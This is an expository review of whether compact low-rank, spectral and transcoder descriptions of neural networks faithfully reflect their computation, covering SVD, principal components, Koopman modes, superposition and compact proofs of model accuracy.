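# Whether compact low-rank descriptions of neural networks are faithful to what the networks compute

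## Compactness, readability and faithfulness defined

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets the constants in that chain, so nobody has written down how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out from the network's internals. Researchers usually study a smaller description in place of the whole chain, such as a handful of directions instead of thousands of numbers. Such a description can be short and readable but wrong about the mechanism, because it can produce the network's answers by a different method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a recent case involving cross-layer transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a network's layers that researchers use to trace how it reaches an answer. In a toy model whose mechanism the experimenters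 knew, the transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the outputs still matched. The question here is whether low-rank descriptions, the most common compact kind, are faithful to what networks compute, and posing it precisely requires some definitions.

### The parts of a transformer

Training sets a network's weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for one particular input.

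Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for each, with $d$ in the hundreds for small models and as high as tens of thousands for large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it in two stages, attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

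$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

Because each layer only adds to the output of earlier layers, a later layer can use what a much earlier one wrote. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) bases its explanation of belief tracking in language models on this property.

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel. For token $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and for each token $j \le i$ it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. Queries and keys are short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head adds $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at $i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based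 Language Models* (2024) therefore studies each head through two products of weight matrices. The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them.

The MLP computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$ separately for each token, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Linear algebra can fully decompose $W_1$ and $W_2$, but not $\phi$.

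A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, usually as a direction in its activations. Researchers look for features by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate an activation $x$ as a sum $x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$ over a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, with nearly all the coefficients $f_i(x)$ at zero for any one input. An SAE description is compact because it uses only a few directions from the dictionary for each input, whereas a low-rank description is compact because it uses the same few directions for every input.

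### Rank, singular values and principal components

A matrix $M$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Mx$, and its rank is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. The singular value decomposition (SVD), which exists for every matrix, makes those directions explicit:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

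Each term multiplies the component of $x$ along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $u_i$. The number of terms $r$ is the rank, and the list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum. Keeping only the $k$ largest terms gives a low-rank approximation.

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds 1,000,000 numbers. A rank-10 approximation needs ten vectors $u_i$ and ten vectors $v_i$ of 1,000 numbers each, about 20,000 in all, or a fiftieth of the original. How much the approximation loses depends on the singular values. It loses little if the first ten are much larger than the rest. But the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, has 1,000 singular values all equal to 1, so a rank-10 approximation loses 990 of the 1,000 directions.

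Eigendecomposition applies only to square matrices, and not to all of those. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix merely rescales, $Mv = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. Given enough independent eigenvectors, $M = P \Lambda P^{-1}$, with the eigenvectors as the columns of $P$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. For a symmetric matrix the singular values are just the eigenvalues without their signs. For other matrices the two can disagree badly. Take

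$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which doubles the second coordinate of its input and writes it into the first. Its singular values are 2 and 0, but both its eigenvalues are 0. Eigenvalues are informative where a matrix writes into the same space it reads from, as an attention head does. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mostly to the current token and whose output-value matrices have large negative eigenvalues, and they suggest that such heads may delete information by writing the negative of what they read.

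Principal components come from data. One collects $n$ activation vectors $x_i$ with mean $\mu$ and forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its component. An SVD of the matrix of centred activations gives the same directions. Elhage and colleagues applied this method to token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream, and found that in wide models the embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. But variance does not measure importance, because a direction along which activations barely vary may still determine an output. The components also depend on which inputs are used.

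### Where the compactness comes from

Low-rank structure enters at three places, and the errors to expect differ.

A compact description can come from compressing activations after training. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) compressed the keys and queries of small transformers that predict closing brackets. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, computed an SVD of them, and then ran the network with every key and query projected onto the first $k$ singular vectors. The result is a proxy model, a working network in which the compact description replaces the original part. Researchers often plot the first few components and assume that the network relies on them. They can test this assumption by building the proxy, though the description still reflects any peculiarities of the 1,000 sequences.

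Factoring the trained weights needs no sample of inputs. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a small transformer in which five second-layer heads had query-key matrices resembling the identity, so that each token attended to tokens similar to itself. The rank of these matrices is too low for them to be the full identity, so the experimenters replaced them with a low-rank approximation of it, and the model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001. This is good evidence that the replacement works on this task, but weaker evidence that it works on inputs from outside the task, where the discarded terms might matter.

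The third place is the architecture itself, as in ordinary attention. With a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and keys of 64, the query-key matrix has 1,000,000 entries but a rank of at most 64, and its two factors contain only 128,000 numbers. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights, describes its heads by the same two low-rank products. Here low rank is a property of the network itself and involves no approximation. Some architectures make whole layers exact sums of simple terms, which constrains what the network can learn.

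### Four tests of faithfulness

A faithful description is true to the computation the network performs. There are four ways to check this, roughly in order of strictness:

1. Same outputs on familiar data. The proxy model and the original agree on inputs like those in the training set.
2. Same outputs out of distribution. They also agree on inputs of a kind absent from the data behind the network or the description, such as brackets nested more deeply than any in training.
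3. Same response to ablation. Remove or overwrite a part of the network, make the corresponding change in the description, and the outputs shift in the same way.
4. Algebraic equality. The description follows from the network's own formulas, part by part, through identities that hold for every input.

Agreement on familiar data is by far the easiest to measure, but it proves the least. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace its use to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. That assumption is false in general. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 transformers that implement six hand-written procedures, with a hundred variants of each, for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly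 once. Four of the procedures sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. All 600 models exceed 96% accuracy, so comparing their answers on this task would hardly distinguish the models that sort from those that count.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps rule out candidate mechanisms, because different mechanisms tend to produce different outputs on some inputs. Friedman and colleagues found that their proxies matched the original network less well on such inputs. But different mechanisms can also produce the same output on every input, as any two correct sorting algorithms do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the steps. They define an explanation as faithful over a set of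 data to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own.

This is a real improvement, but it can miss differences in how a layer computes its output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate, $y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it models the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes activations. On varied inputs the transcoder recovered the true units almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$, because its training rewards using few features at a time and this feature replaces three. The original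 network has no unit for $p$. A layer-by-layer comparison of activations need not reveal this, since the transcoder's output on $p$ is correct.

An intervention does reveal the difference. If the first coordinate of $p$ is nudged, only the first output of the original network changes, whereas the memorised feature responds to all three coordinates together and shifts all three outputs. Olah shows this with Jacobians, which are tables of how each output changes with each input. He found that penalising the difference between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's largely removed the spurious feature. He presents the work as preliminary. His toy model, where the right answer is known, shows that transcoders can go wrong in this way, but not how often real ones do.

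Algebraic equality needs no experiment. The usual presentation of attention stacks the results $r^h$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and obtain

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h} r^{h}.$$

The heads therefore contribute independently and additively on every input. But this exact description is not unique. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Likewise, any factorisation $M = CF$ equals $(CR)(R^{-1}F)$ for every invertible $R$. All these versions are equally exact, and the algebra gives no reason to treat the terms of any one version as the units the network "really" uses.

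Sun and Toneva also offer a formal definition that allows for error. Let the task $S$ be a set of inputs, and let $K$ be a circuit, a graph of causes and effects that reproduces the network's output on $S$. Let $A$ be a more abstract causal model, whose variables stand for groups of $K$'s variables and preserve the causal relations among them. Then $A$ is an $\eta$-faithful interpretation of $K$ if its output approximates $K$'s with error at most $\eta$ across the inputs in $S$. The numerical bound covers only outputs, so its strength depends heavily on the choice of $S$. If $S$ contains only familiar inputs, the bound amounts to the familiar-data test with a tolerance. Only the condition that $A$ preserves causal relations constrains the mechanism.

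It also has a degenerate solution, as Sun and Toneva point out, because every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. The same is true of a whole network, so a printout of all its weights passes every test on the list without helping anyone understand the network.

### Legible, plausible, faithful

So faithfulness cannot be the only aim, but shortening a description does not necessarily make it easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file compresses its contents but is not obviously easier to understand than they are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the second part of their series, distinguishes three measures of simplicity (parsimony, conciseness and complexity) that may rank the same explanations differently, and it treats accuracy as a separate virtue.

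People also want descriptions to be readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own intuitive explanation. Cutting a matrix to rank 10 helps with simulatability, although 20,000 numbers are still far too many to work through by hand. It may not help with decomposability, since a singular vector with 1,000 entries need not correspond to anything with a name. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a clearly labelled parameter can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the sign of the weight on vaccination may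 depend on whether the model also includes old age.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted content words signal a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings and user performance should play no part in judging faithfulness. That seems right, and it applies quite strongly to singular vectors and features, where the usual evidence for an interpretation is that a person saw a theme in the top examples.

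Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An interpretation is an approximation, they argue, so it loses information and must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Their argument holds for truncated matrices and principal components. It does not apply to exact rewritings, which lose no information, though these may not be short.

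In an intrinsically interpretable model, the structure is supposed to be its own explanation. Such models are also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the neural version as an architecture with interpretability built in and enforced by constraints, so that the network produces an explanation along with its prediction. Post-hoc methods apply a separate explainer to a finished model. Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks by the kind of explanation they offer: scores for parts of the input, transparent component functions, named concepts (as in concept bottleneck models), comparisons with representative cases, or logical rules.

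Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim until someone has verified it with the same tests that post-hoc methods face. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how models reach their decisions. In a newer case, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in 2025 with only a small fraction of their weights nonzero, so that small circuits for narrow tasks would be readable. A replication posted on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the models compute.

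## What the mathematics of low-rank and spectral descriptions guarantees

No matrix of the same rank is closer to the original than the truncated SVD. Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved this in 1936, and their theorem is a large part of why low-rank descriptions seem trustworthy. But the theorem is about the distance between matrices, and a network can behave very differently after a small change to one of its matrices.

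### What the Eckart–Young theorem optimises

Let $M_k$ be the sum of the $k$ largest terms in the SVD of $M$. For every matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$,

$$\|M - M_k\|_F = \sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2} \;\le\; \|M - B\|_F,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $M_k$ is also optimal if one measures the error by how far it can stretch an input of length 1, and that error is exactly $\sigma_{k+1}$. It follows that

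$$\|Mx - M_k x\| \le \sigma_{k+1}\|x\| \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The error bound $\sigma_{k+1}\|x\|$ holds on unfamiliar inputs as much as on familiar ones, but it covers the output of one matrix only. Bounding the error in the network's output also requires knowing how much the later layers can amplify a change. If they turn a change of size $\varepsilon$ into a change of at most $L\varepsilon$, the final error is at most $L\sigma_{k+1}\|x\|$. $L$ is the largest singular value for a linear layer and 1 for ReLU. For a chain of layers, it is at most the product of the layers' individual values, which can be enormous. A function that jumps, such as picking the highest-scoring word, has no finite $L$.

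For activations, the theorem guarantees that the first $k$ principal components give the smallest mean squared error of any $k$-dimensional reconstruction. Suppose a layer's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, $x_1$ with variance 100 and $x_2$ with variance 1, both symmetric around zero. The network's output is the sign of $x_2$. The first principal component is the $x_1$ axis, which has about 99% of the variance. A proxy model that keeps only this component sets $x_2$ to zero for every input, so it always gives the same answer and is right half the time. Keeping only $x_2$, which has about 1% of the variance, would reproduce the output perfectly.

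The ordering also depends partly on scale. If the layer that writes $x_2$ multiplied it by 100, and the layer that reads it divided it by 100, the network would compute the same function, but $x_2$ would have variance 10,000 and become the leading component. The theorem doesn't determine whether trained networks put important computations in low-variance directions, so that has to be tested empirically.

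### Perpendicular directions and overlapping features

A low-rank matrix can be factored in many ways, because $UV = (UG)(G^{-1}V)$ for every invertible $G$. The SVD selects one factorization by requiring the input directions to be mutually perpendicular, and the output directions too. When the singular values are all different, this determines the directions up to sign, so the result is reproducible. But the directions may not match the network's features, which need not be perpendicular.

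The matrix $M = aa^\top + bb^\top$ is built from two features of equal strength, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. Its singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. The singular vector for 1.5 lies halfway between $a$ and $b$, and the one for 0.5 is perpendicular to it, so neither is a feature. A rank-1 approximation keeps only the component that $a$ and $b$ share, so it gives identical outputs for the inputs $a$ and $b$. The SVD recovers the original terms if the features are perpendicular in both the input and output spaces and differ in strength, but those are strong conditions.

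They cannot all hold when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, a situation called superposition. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, illustrate it with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it:

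$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 lies along the coin axis. The repeated eigenvalue 3/2 determines the plane of the hand game but not the axes within it, since any two perpendicular axes in the plane work equally well. At most one of them can line up with a hand sign. A rank-2 approximation must drop one axis of the plane, and by the Eckart–Young theorem every choice gives the same approximation error. But dropping the vertical axis makes rock and paper the same vector, while dropping the horizontal axis keeps all three signs distinct.

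Ivanov and colleagues therefore interpret eigenspaces as groups of related features. For each feature, they compute the share of its squared length that falls in each eigenspace. In a standard toy model of superposition, they prove that each feature lies entirely within a single eigenspace once the features have filled the available capacity. So a spectrum can be a good guide to which features interact even when no singular vector is a feature. However, this method requires a list of feature vectors. For a pretrained model, researchers have to find those vectors by other means or treat the columns of a weight matrix as if they were features.

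### Nonlinearities and changes of basis

Even a perfect set of directions for the weights would not stay valid through an MLP's nonlinearity, because the result of ReLU depends on the basis in which it is applied. In the original basis, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Described by its sum and difference, the same vector is $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2) = (0, 2)$. Neither number is negative, so ReLU changes nothing in this basis, and converting back gives $(1, -1)$.

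ReLU commutes with reordering the neurons and with multiplying them by positive numbers, but not with rotating them. The neuron axes are therefore special inside an MLP, and singular vectors generally do not lie along them. An SVD of the input matrix $W_1$ writes the input to the nonlinearity exactly as $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i (v_i^\top x)$ for every $x$. But the nonlinearity acts on the sum, and one cannot apply it term by term. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + (-1)) = 0$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$. The SVDs of $W_1$ and the output matrix $W_2$ therefore show which directions the MLP reads and which it can write, but not how the nonlinearity connects them. Bilinear layers avoid this problem because they have no element-wise nonlinearity.

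### The Koopman operator applied to depth

Another way to describe a nonlinear system linearly is to use more dimensions. The Koopman operator, which comes from the study of systems that change over time, does this. Dhor and Chen apply it to transformers in *Intrinsic Structure* (preprint, August 2026). They want an object that is determined by the model, unlike SAE dictionaries, whose features differ materially from one training run to the next.

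They begin by treating depth as time. Fix one token and follow its residual-stream vector $x_\ell$ from layer to layer. Dhor and Chen count what attention adds from other tokens as an outside input $u_\ell$, much as an engineer treats the steering of a car. Leaving out normalisation, each layer is then one time step:

$$x_{\ell+1} = F(x_\ell, u_\ell) = x_\ell + u_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(x_\ell + u_\ell).$$

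$F$ is nonlinear, but the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself. It maps a function $\psi$ to the function that evaluates $\psi$ one step later, $(\mathcal{K}\psi)(x, u) = \psi(F(x, u))$. $\mathcal{K}$ is linear for any $F$, because evaluating a sum of two functions one step later gives the sum of their later values.

Tracking extra quantities can make a nonlinear system linear. In one small system, each step replaces $x$ with $ax$ and $y$ with $by + cx^2$. The rule for $y$ is nonlinear, but $x^2$ becomes $a^2x^2$, so the new values of $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ are all linear combinations of the old ones. A 3 by 3 matrix therefore describes the system exactly, and its eigenvalues are $a$, $b$ and $a^2$. The method works here because updating these three quantities never requires a fourth. Mathematicians call such a list of quantities invariant.

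For a transformer, Dhor and Chen choose a dictionary $\Psi = (\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N)$ that combines leading principal directions with random wave-shaped functions of the state. If the dictionary is invariant, they write the step as

$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) = A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B u_\ell.$$

The component along an eigenvector of $A$ grows from one layer to the next if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, stays about the same size if that value is near 1, and shrinks if it is smaller. Changing the dictionary's basis by an invertible matrix $T$ replaces $A$ with $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The spectrum therefore does not depend on the choice of basis, although matrix factors do.

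The main theorem describes how accurately $M$ samples of activations (here $M$ is a count, not a matrix) determine that spectrum. If least squares is used to estimate $A$, the error in the eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to $M^{-1/2}$, so four times the data halves the error. The proof combines three standard facts: sample averages converge at this rate, the least-squares solution therefore does too, and an error in $A$ moves its eigenvalues by at most $\kappa$ times the size of the error. The factor $\kappa$ equals 1 when the eigenvectors of $A$ are perpendicular and grows as they become nearly parallel. Dhor and Chen also prove that no other estimator's error can shrink at a faster rate as $M$ grows.

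Eigenvectors are much harder to estimate than eigenvalues, because when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny error can rotate their eigenvectors a long way. For GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, the guarantees are calculated to begin at about $10^7$ samples for eigenvalues and $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ for eigenvectors. The experiments used about 400,000 samples. Both thresholds are rough because they depend on an unknown constant, but the gap of nine orders of magnitude between them matters a great deal, since people interpret a spectral description by looking at its eigenvectors.

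### Principal components against Koopman modes

Dhor and Chen then compare the eigenvectors of $A$, which they call Koopman modes, with principal components. Principal components are always perpendicular because a covariance matrix is symmetric. If every principal component were also a Koopman mode, the modes would be perpendicular too. A matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal. So if $A$ is not normal, the directions of most variance and the directions that carry information across depth cannot be the same set.

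Dhor and Chen conclude that the object one can identify is different from the object one can read. The theorem is correct, but it does not support this conclusion on its own. It rules out complete agreement between two sets of directions but allows them to agree closely. Dhor and Chen give a family of 2 by 2 matrices in which the mismatch reaches 89.7 degrees at $\kappa \approx 500$, but they state that other non-normal matrices need not behave like this. The proof also does not involve readability, so the conclusion needs the further premise that principal components are the readable directions. The variance example gives some reason to doubt that premise.

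Non-normality, unlike the spectrum, also depends on the choice of coordinates. Any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors becomes diagonal, and therefore normal, when those eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, so the dissociation holds for a particular way of writing the dictionary. The proof also assumes that one matrix $A$ acts at every layer, that all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and that the attention inputs behave like uncorrelated noise. But Dhor and Chen had to fit a separate $A$ at each layer, and when they added the length of the residual vector to the dictionary, each of their three models had an eigenvalue above 1.

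### Measurements on three language models

Dhor and Chen tested the theory on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, using text from Wikipedia. Nobody knows the true spectrum of a pretrained model, so they fitted $A$ separately on two halves of the data, paired the eigenvalues from the two fits and recorded the largest difference within any pair. The table gives their main measurements.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
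|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of convergence (theory: −0.5) | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
| Relative error of the linear fit | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| $\kappa$ of the eigenvectors | 78.7 | 38.2 | 494.7 |
| Highest correlation between state and attention input | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Shift in the spectrum after removing this overlap, as a multiple of sampling noise | 6.8 | 9.1 | 5.2 |

The spectrum converged on all three models, but only Qwen3-8B-Base matched the predicted rate. At GPT-2 small's rate, halving the error takes about eleven times as much data, rather than the predicted four. Even Qwen converged at the predicted rate only for the largest mismatch. Its median mismatch shrank more slowly, with an exponent of −0.338. Dhor and Chen ruled out heavy-tailed activations and correlations within documents as causes of the slower convergence. They favour the explanation that there were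 too few samples for the theoretical rate to set in.

Agreement between halves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because least squares gives a stable answer even when the linear equation is wrong. A dictionary of random directions also converged, at about the same rate on GPT-2 small. There is better evidence that the fits track something real: once the dictionary included the vector's length, an eigenvalue above 1 appeared that was close to the measured growth in length per layer. The eigenvalue was 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291 for the three models, and the measured growth was 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326.

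The hardest test used indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier work has identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this. Dhor and Chen removed directions from the residual stream at layer 9 and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. Removing eight principal components cut it by 60%, compared with 25% for eight Koopman modes, while random directions never cut it by more than 7%. Removing 32 principal components or modes cut it by 67% and 41%, respectively. The modes also overlapped little with the known heads. Three-quarters of all the modes captured only 0.26 of the space written by the heads that copy the name, compared with 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8.

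The choice of modes was also unstable, which is a more serious problem for the claim of identifiability. When Dhor and Chen picked the 16 most relevant modes from separate samples of data, the spaces those modes spanned had a median agreement of only 0.29. This is consistent with the very large number of samples needed to recover eigenvectors. Stable eigenvalues do not help a researcher identify which part of the network is responsible for a behaviour.

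When a few directions at one layer were used to predict the state at a later layer, the advantage of principal components over Koopman modes fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best possible predictor and a random one. This gives some support to the idea that the modes concern transport. But they never predicted better than principal components, so the experiment gives no example of a task on which the modes are the better description.

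Dhor and Chen report several other failures. They preregistered a prediction that SAE features would be further from invariance than their own spectral dictionary or random directions in at least 80% of cases, but this held in 49%. The result depended on which SAE features they selected. Those that fire most often had about twice the error of the spectral dictionary, while those with the highest variance had about 0.7 times its error. Training SAEs with a penalty for non-invariance made the spectrum 41% more reproducible but reduced the average similarity between features from different training runs from 0.526 to 0.428. They also proposed comparing spectra to decide whether two models compute in the same way. This criterion classed all 36 pairs from different model families as different, but it also did so for all nine pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights.

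### What the spectrum depends on

The table's lower rows are relevant to two assumptions behind the word "identifiable". One is that the dictionary is invariant. The linear fit leaves relative errors between 0.154 and 0.301, so none of the dictionaries is invariant, and Dhor and Chen acknowledge that more data does not remove the resulting bias. The spectrum depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so someone who starts from a different set of functions may converge just as reliably on different eigenvalues. This is a milder form of the dependence on method that Dhor and Chen object to in SAEs.

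The other is that attention counts as an outside input. This is a convention, because a layer computes its attention output from the same residual stream. The correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 show that some part of the input is nearly a function of the state. The state explains only 8% to 22% of the input's variance, but removing the overlapping part before fitting moved the spectrum by five to nine times the sampling noise. Two reasonable conventions therefore lead to clearly different spectra, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. Dhor and Chen call this the sharpest open modelling question in their framework.

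Treating depth as time raises a similar difficulty. A single matrix $A$ fitted to all the layers of GPT-2 small had a relative error of 0.433, compared with 0.263 for separate fits to each layer. The eigenvectors of one layer's matrix are the directions which that matrix only rescales, and without a shared matrix they may not be the relevant directions at the next layer. The theory also includes formulas for predicting the effect of interventions from the spectrum, but Dhor and Chen have not yet checked them against a real model.

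### Proofs about a whole network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove bounds on how often a very small transformer gives the right answer, and use them to test a low-rank explanation of the model. Neither the Eckart–Young theorem nor the Koopman theorem provides such a bound. The model reads four integers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has 32 dimensions and one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starts, which had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

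The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its matrix of attention scores for every pair of query and key numbers is as good a case for a rank-1 description as one is likely to find, since the largest singular value was about 7,800 and the next about 13. The dominant term is almost constant across queries and rises steadily with the key, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it.

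A proof here combines a program that computes a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip cases, but it must use the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that overwrites the unexplained parts with the most damaging values instead of with zeros or averages.

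Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds on accuracy. Checking every input took about $2^{47}$ operations. A proof that separated the head's attention from its copying, and ignored word order, took about $2^{25}$ and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that used more of the explanation took about $2^{21}$ or $2^{22}$ operations. The best of them guaranteed 70.2%, and a version with the low-rank description of attention guaranteed 67.5%. The low-rank step did not reduce the proof's total computation at this size, because the copying part of the head still needed full matrix multiplications. Gross and colleagues found no way to compress that part.

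They also checked whether a more faithful explanation gives a better bound at the same length. They measured faithfulness by the ratio of the attention matrix's largest singular value to its second largest, which is high when a rank-1 description leaves little out. Across the 151 models, a higher ratio was associated with a tighter bound. The relation was modest even in the group of proofs where it was clearest. There, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound, and an increase of 100 in the ratio corresponded to a bound about two percentage points tighter. The ratio is also a narrow measure of faithfulness because it covers only one matrix, not the whole explanation.

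*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. Running the model on every input gives a tight bound without requiring any understanding, while a short proof may give a bound too loose to guarantee anything. A proof that is both short and tight is strong evidence of understanding, because it covers inputs without running them, including some that nobody tested.

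### How small errors compound

The attention matrix is a product of four matrices: the query-side embedding, the query weights, the key weights and the key-side embedding. To save computation, Gross and colleagues took the largest terms out of each matrix and handled those exactly. This left an error matrix, the product of the four remainders. The proof needs an upper limit on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the error matrix, because that difference is the most the error could favour one number over another.

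For the model they examined most closely, the true error was under 1.85. Moving up by one number raises the raw attention score by about 7 on average, so the error is about a quarter of a step and can hardly matter. But computing the error directly requires multiplying out the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid. Multiplying them out and then using only the largest singular value of the result gives an upper bound of 10.7. Using the largest singular value of each leftover matrix separately (about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4) gives an upper bound of 43. That is 23 times the true error and about six steps, so this bound can't rule out an error that reverses the order of numbers as far apart as 20 and 26.

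The bound is so loose because multiplying the singular values assumes the worst alignment, where each matrix's most-stretched direction feeds exactly into the next's. In practice, the leftover matrices look like noise and mostly do not line up, but a proof cannot assume this without justification. Gross and colleagues describe 43 as still usable in their appendix, but they report in the main text that approximating the factors separately leads to a trivial bound on performance. The method used to bound the error can matter more than the approximation. With a low-rank description of the path that bypasses the attention head, the guaranteed accuracy was 63.3% under a careful bound on the leftover and about 0.0003% under a bound from singular values alone.

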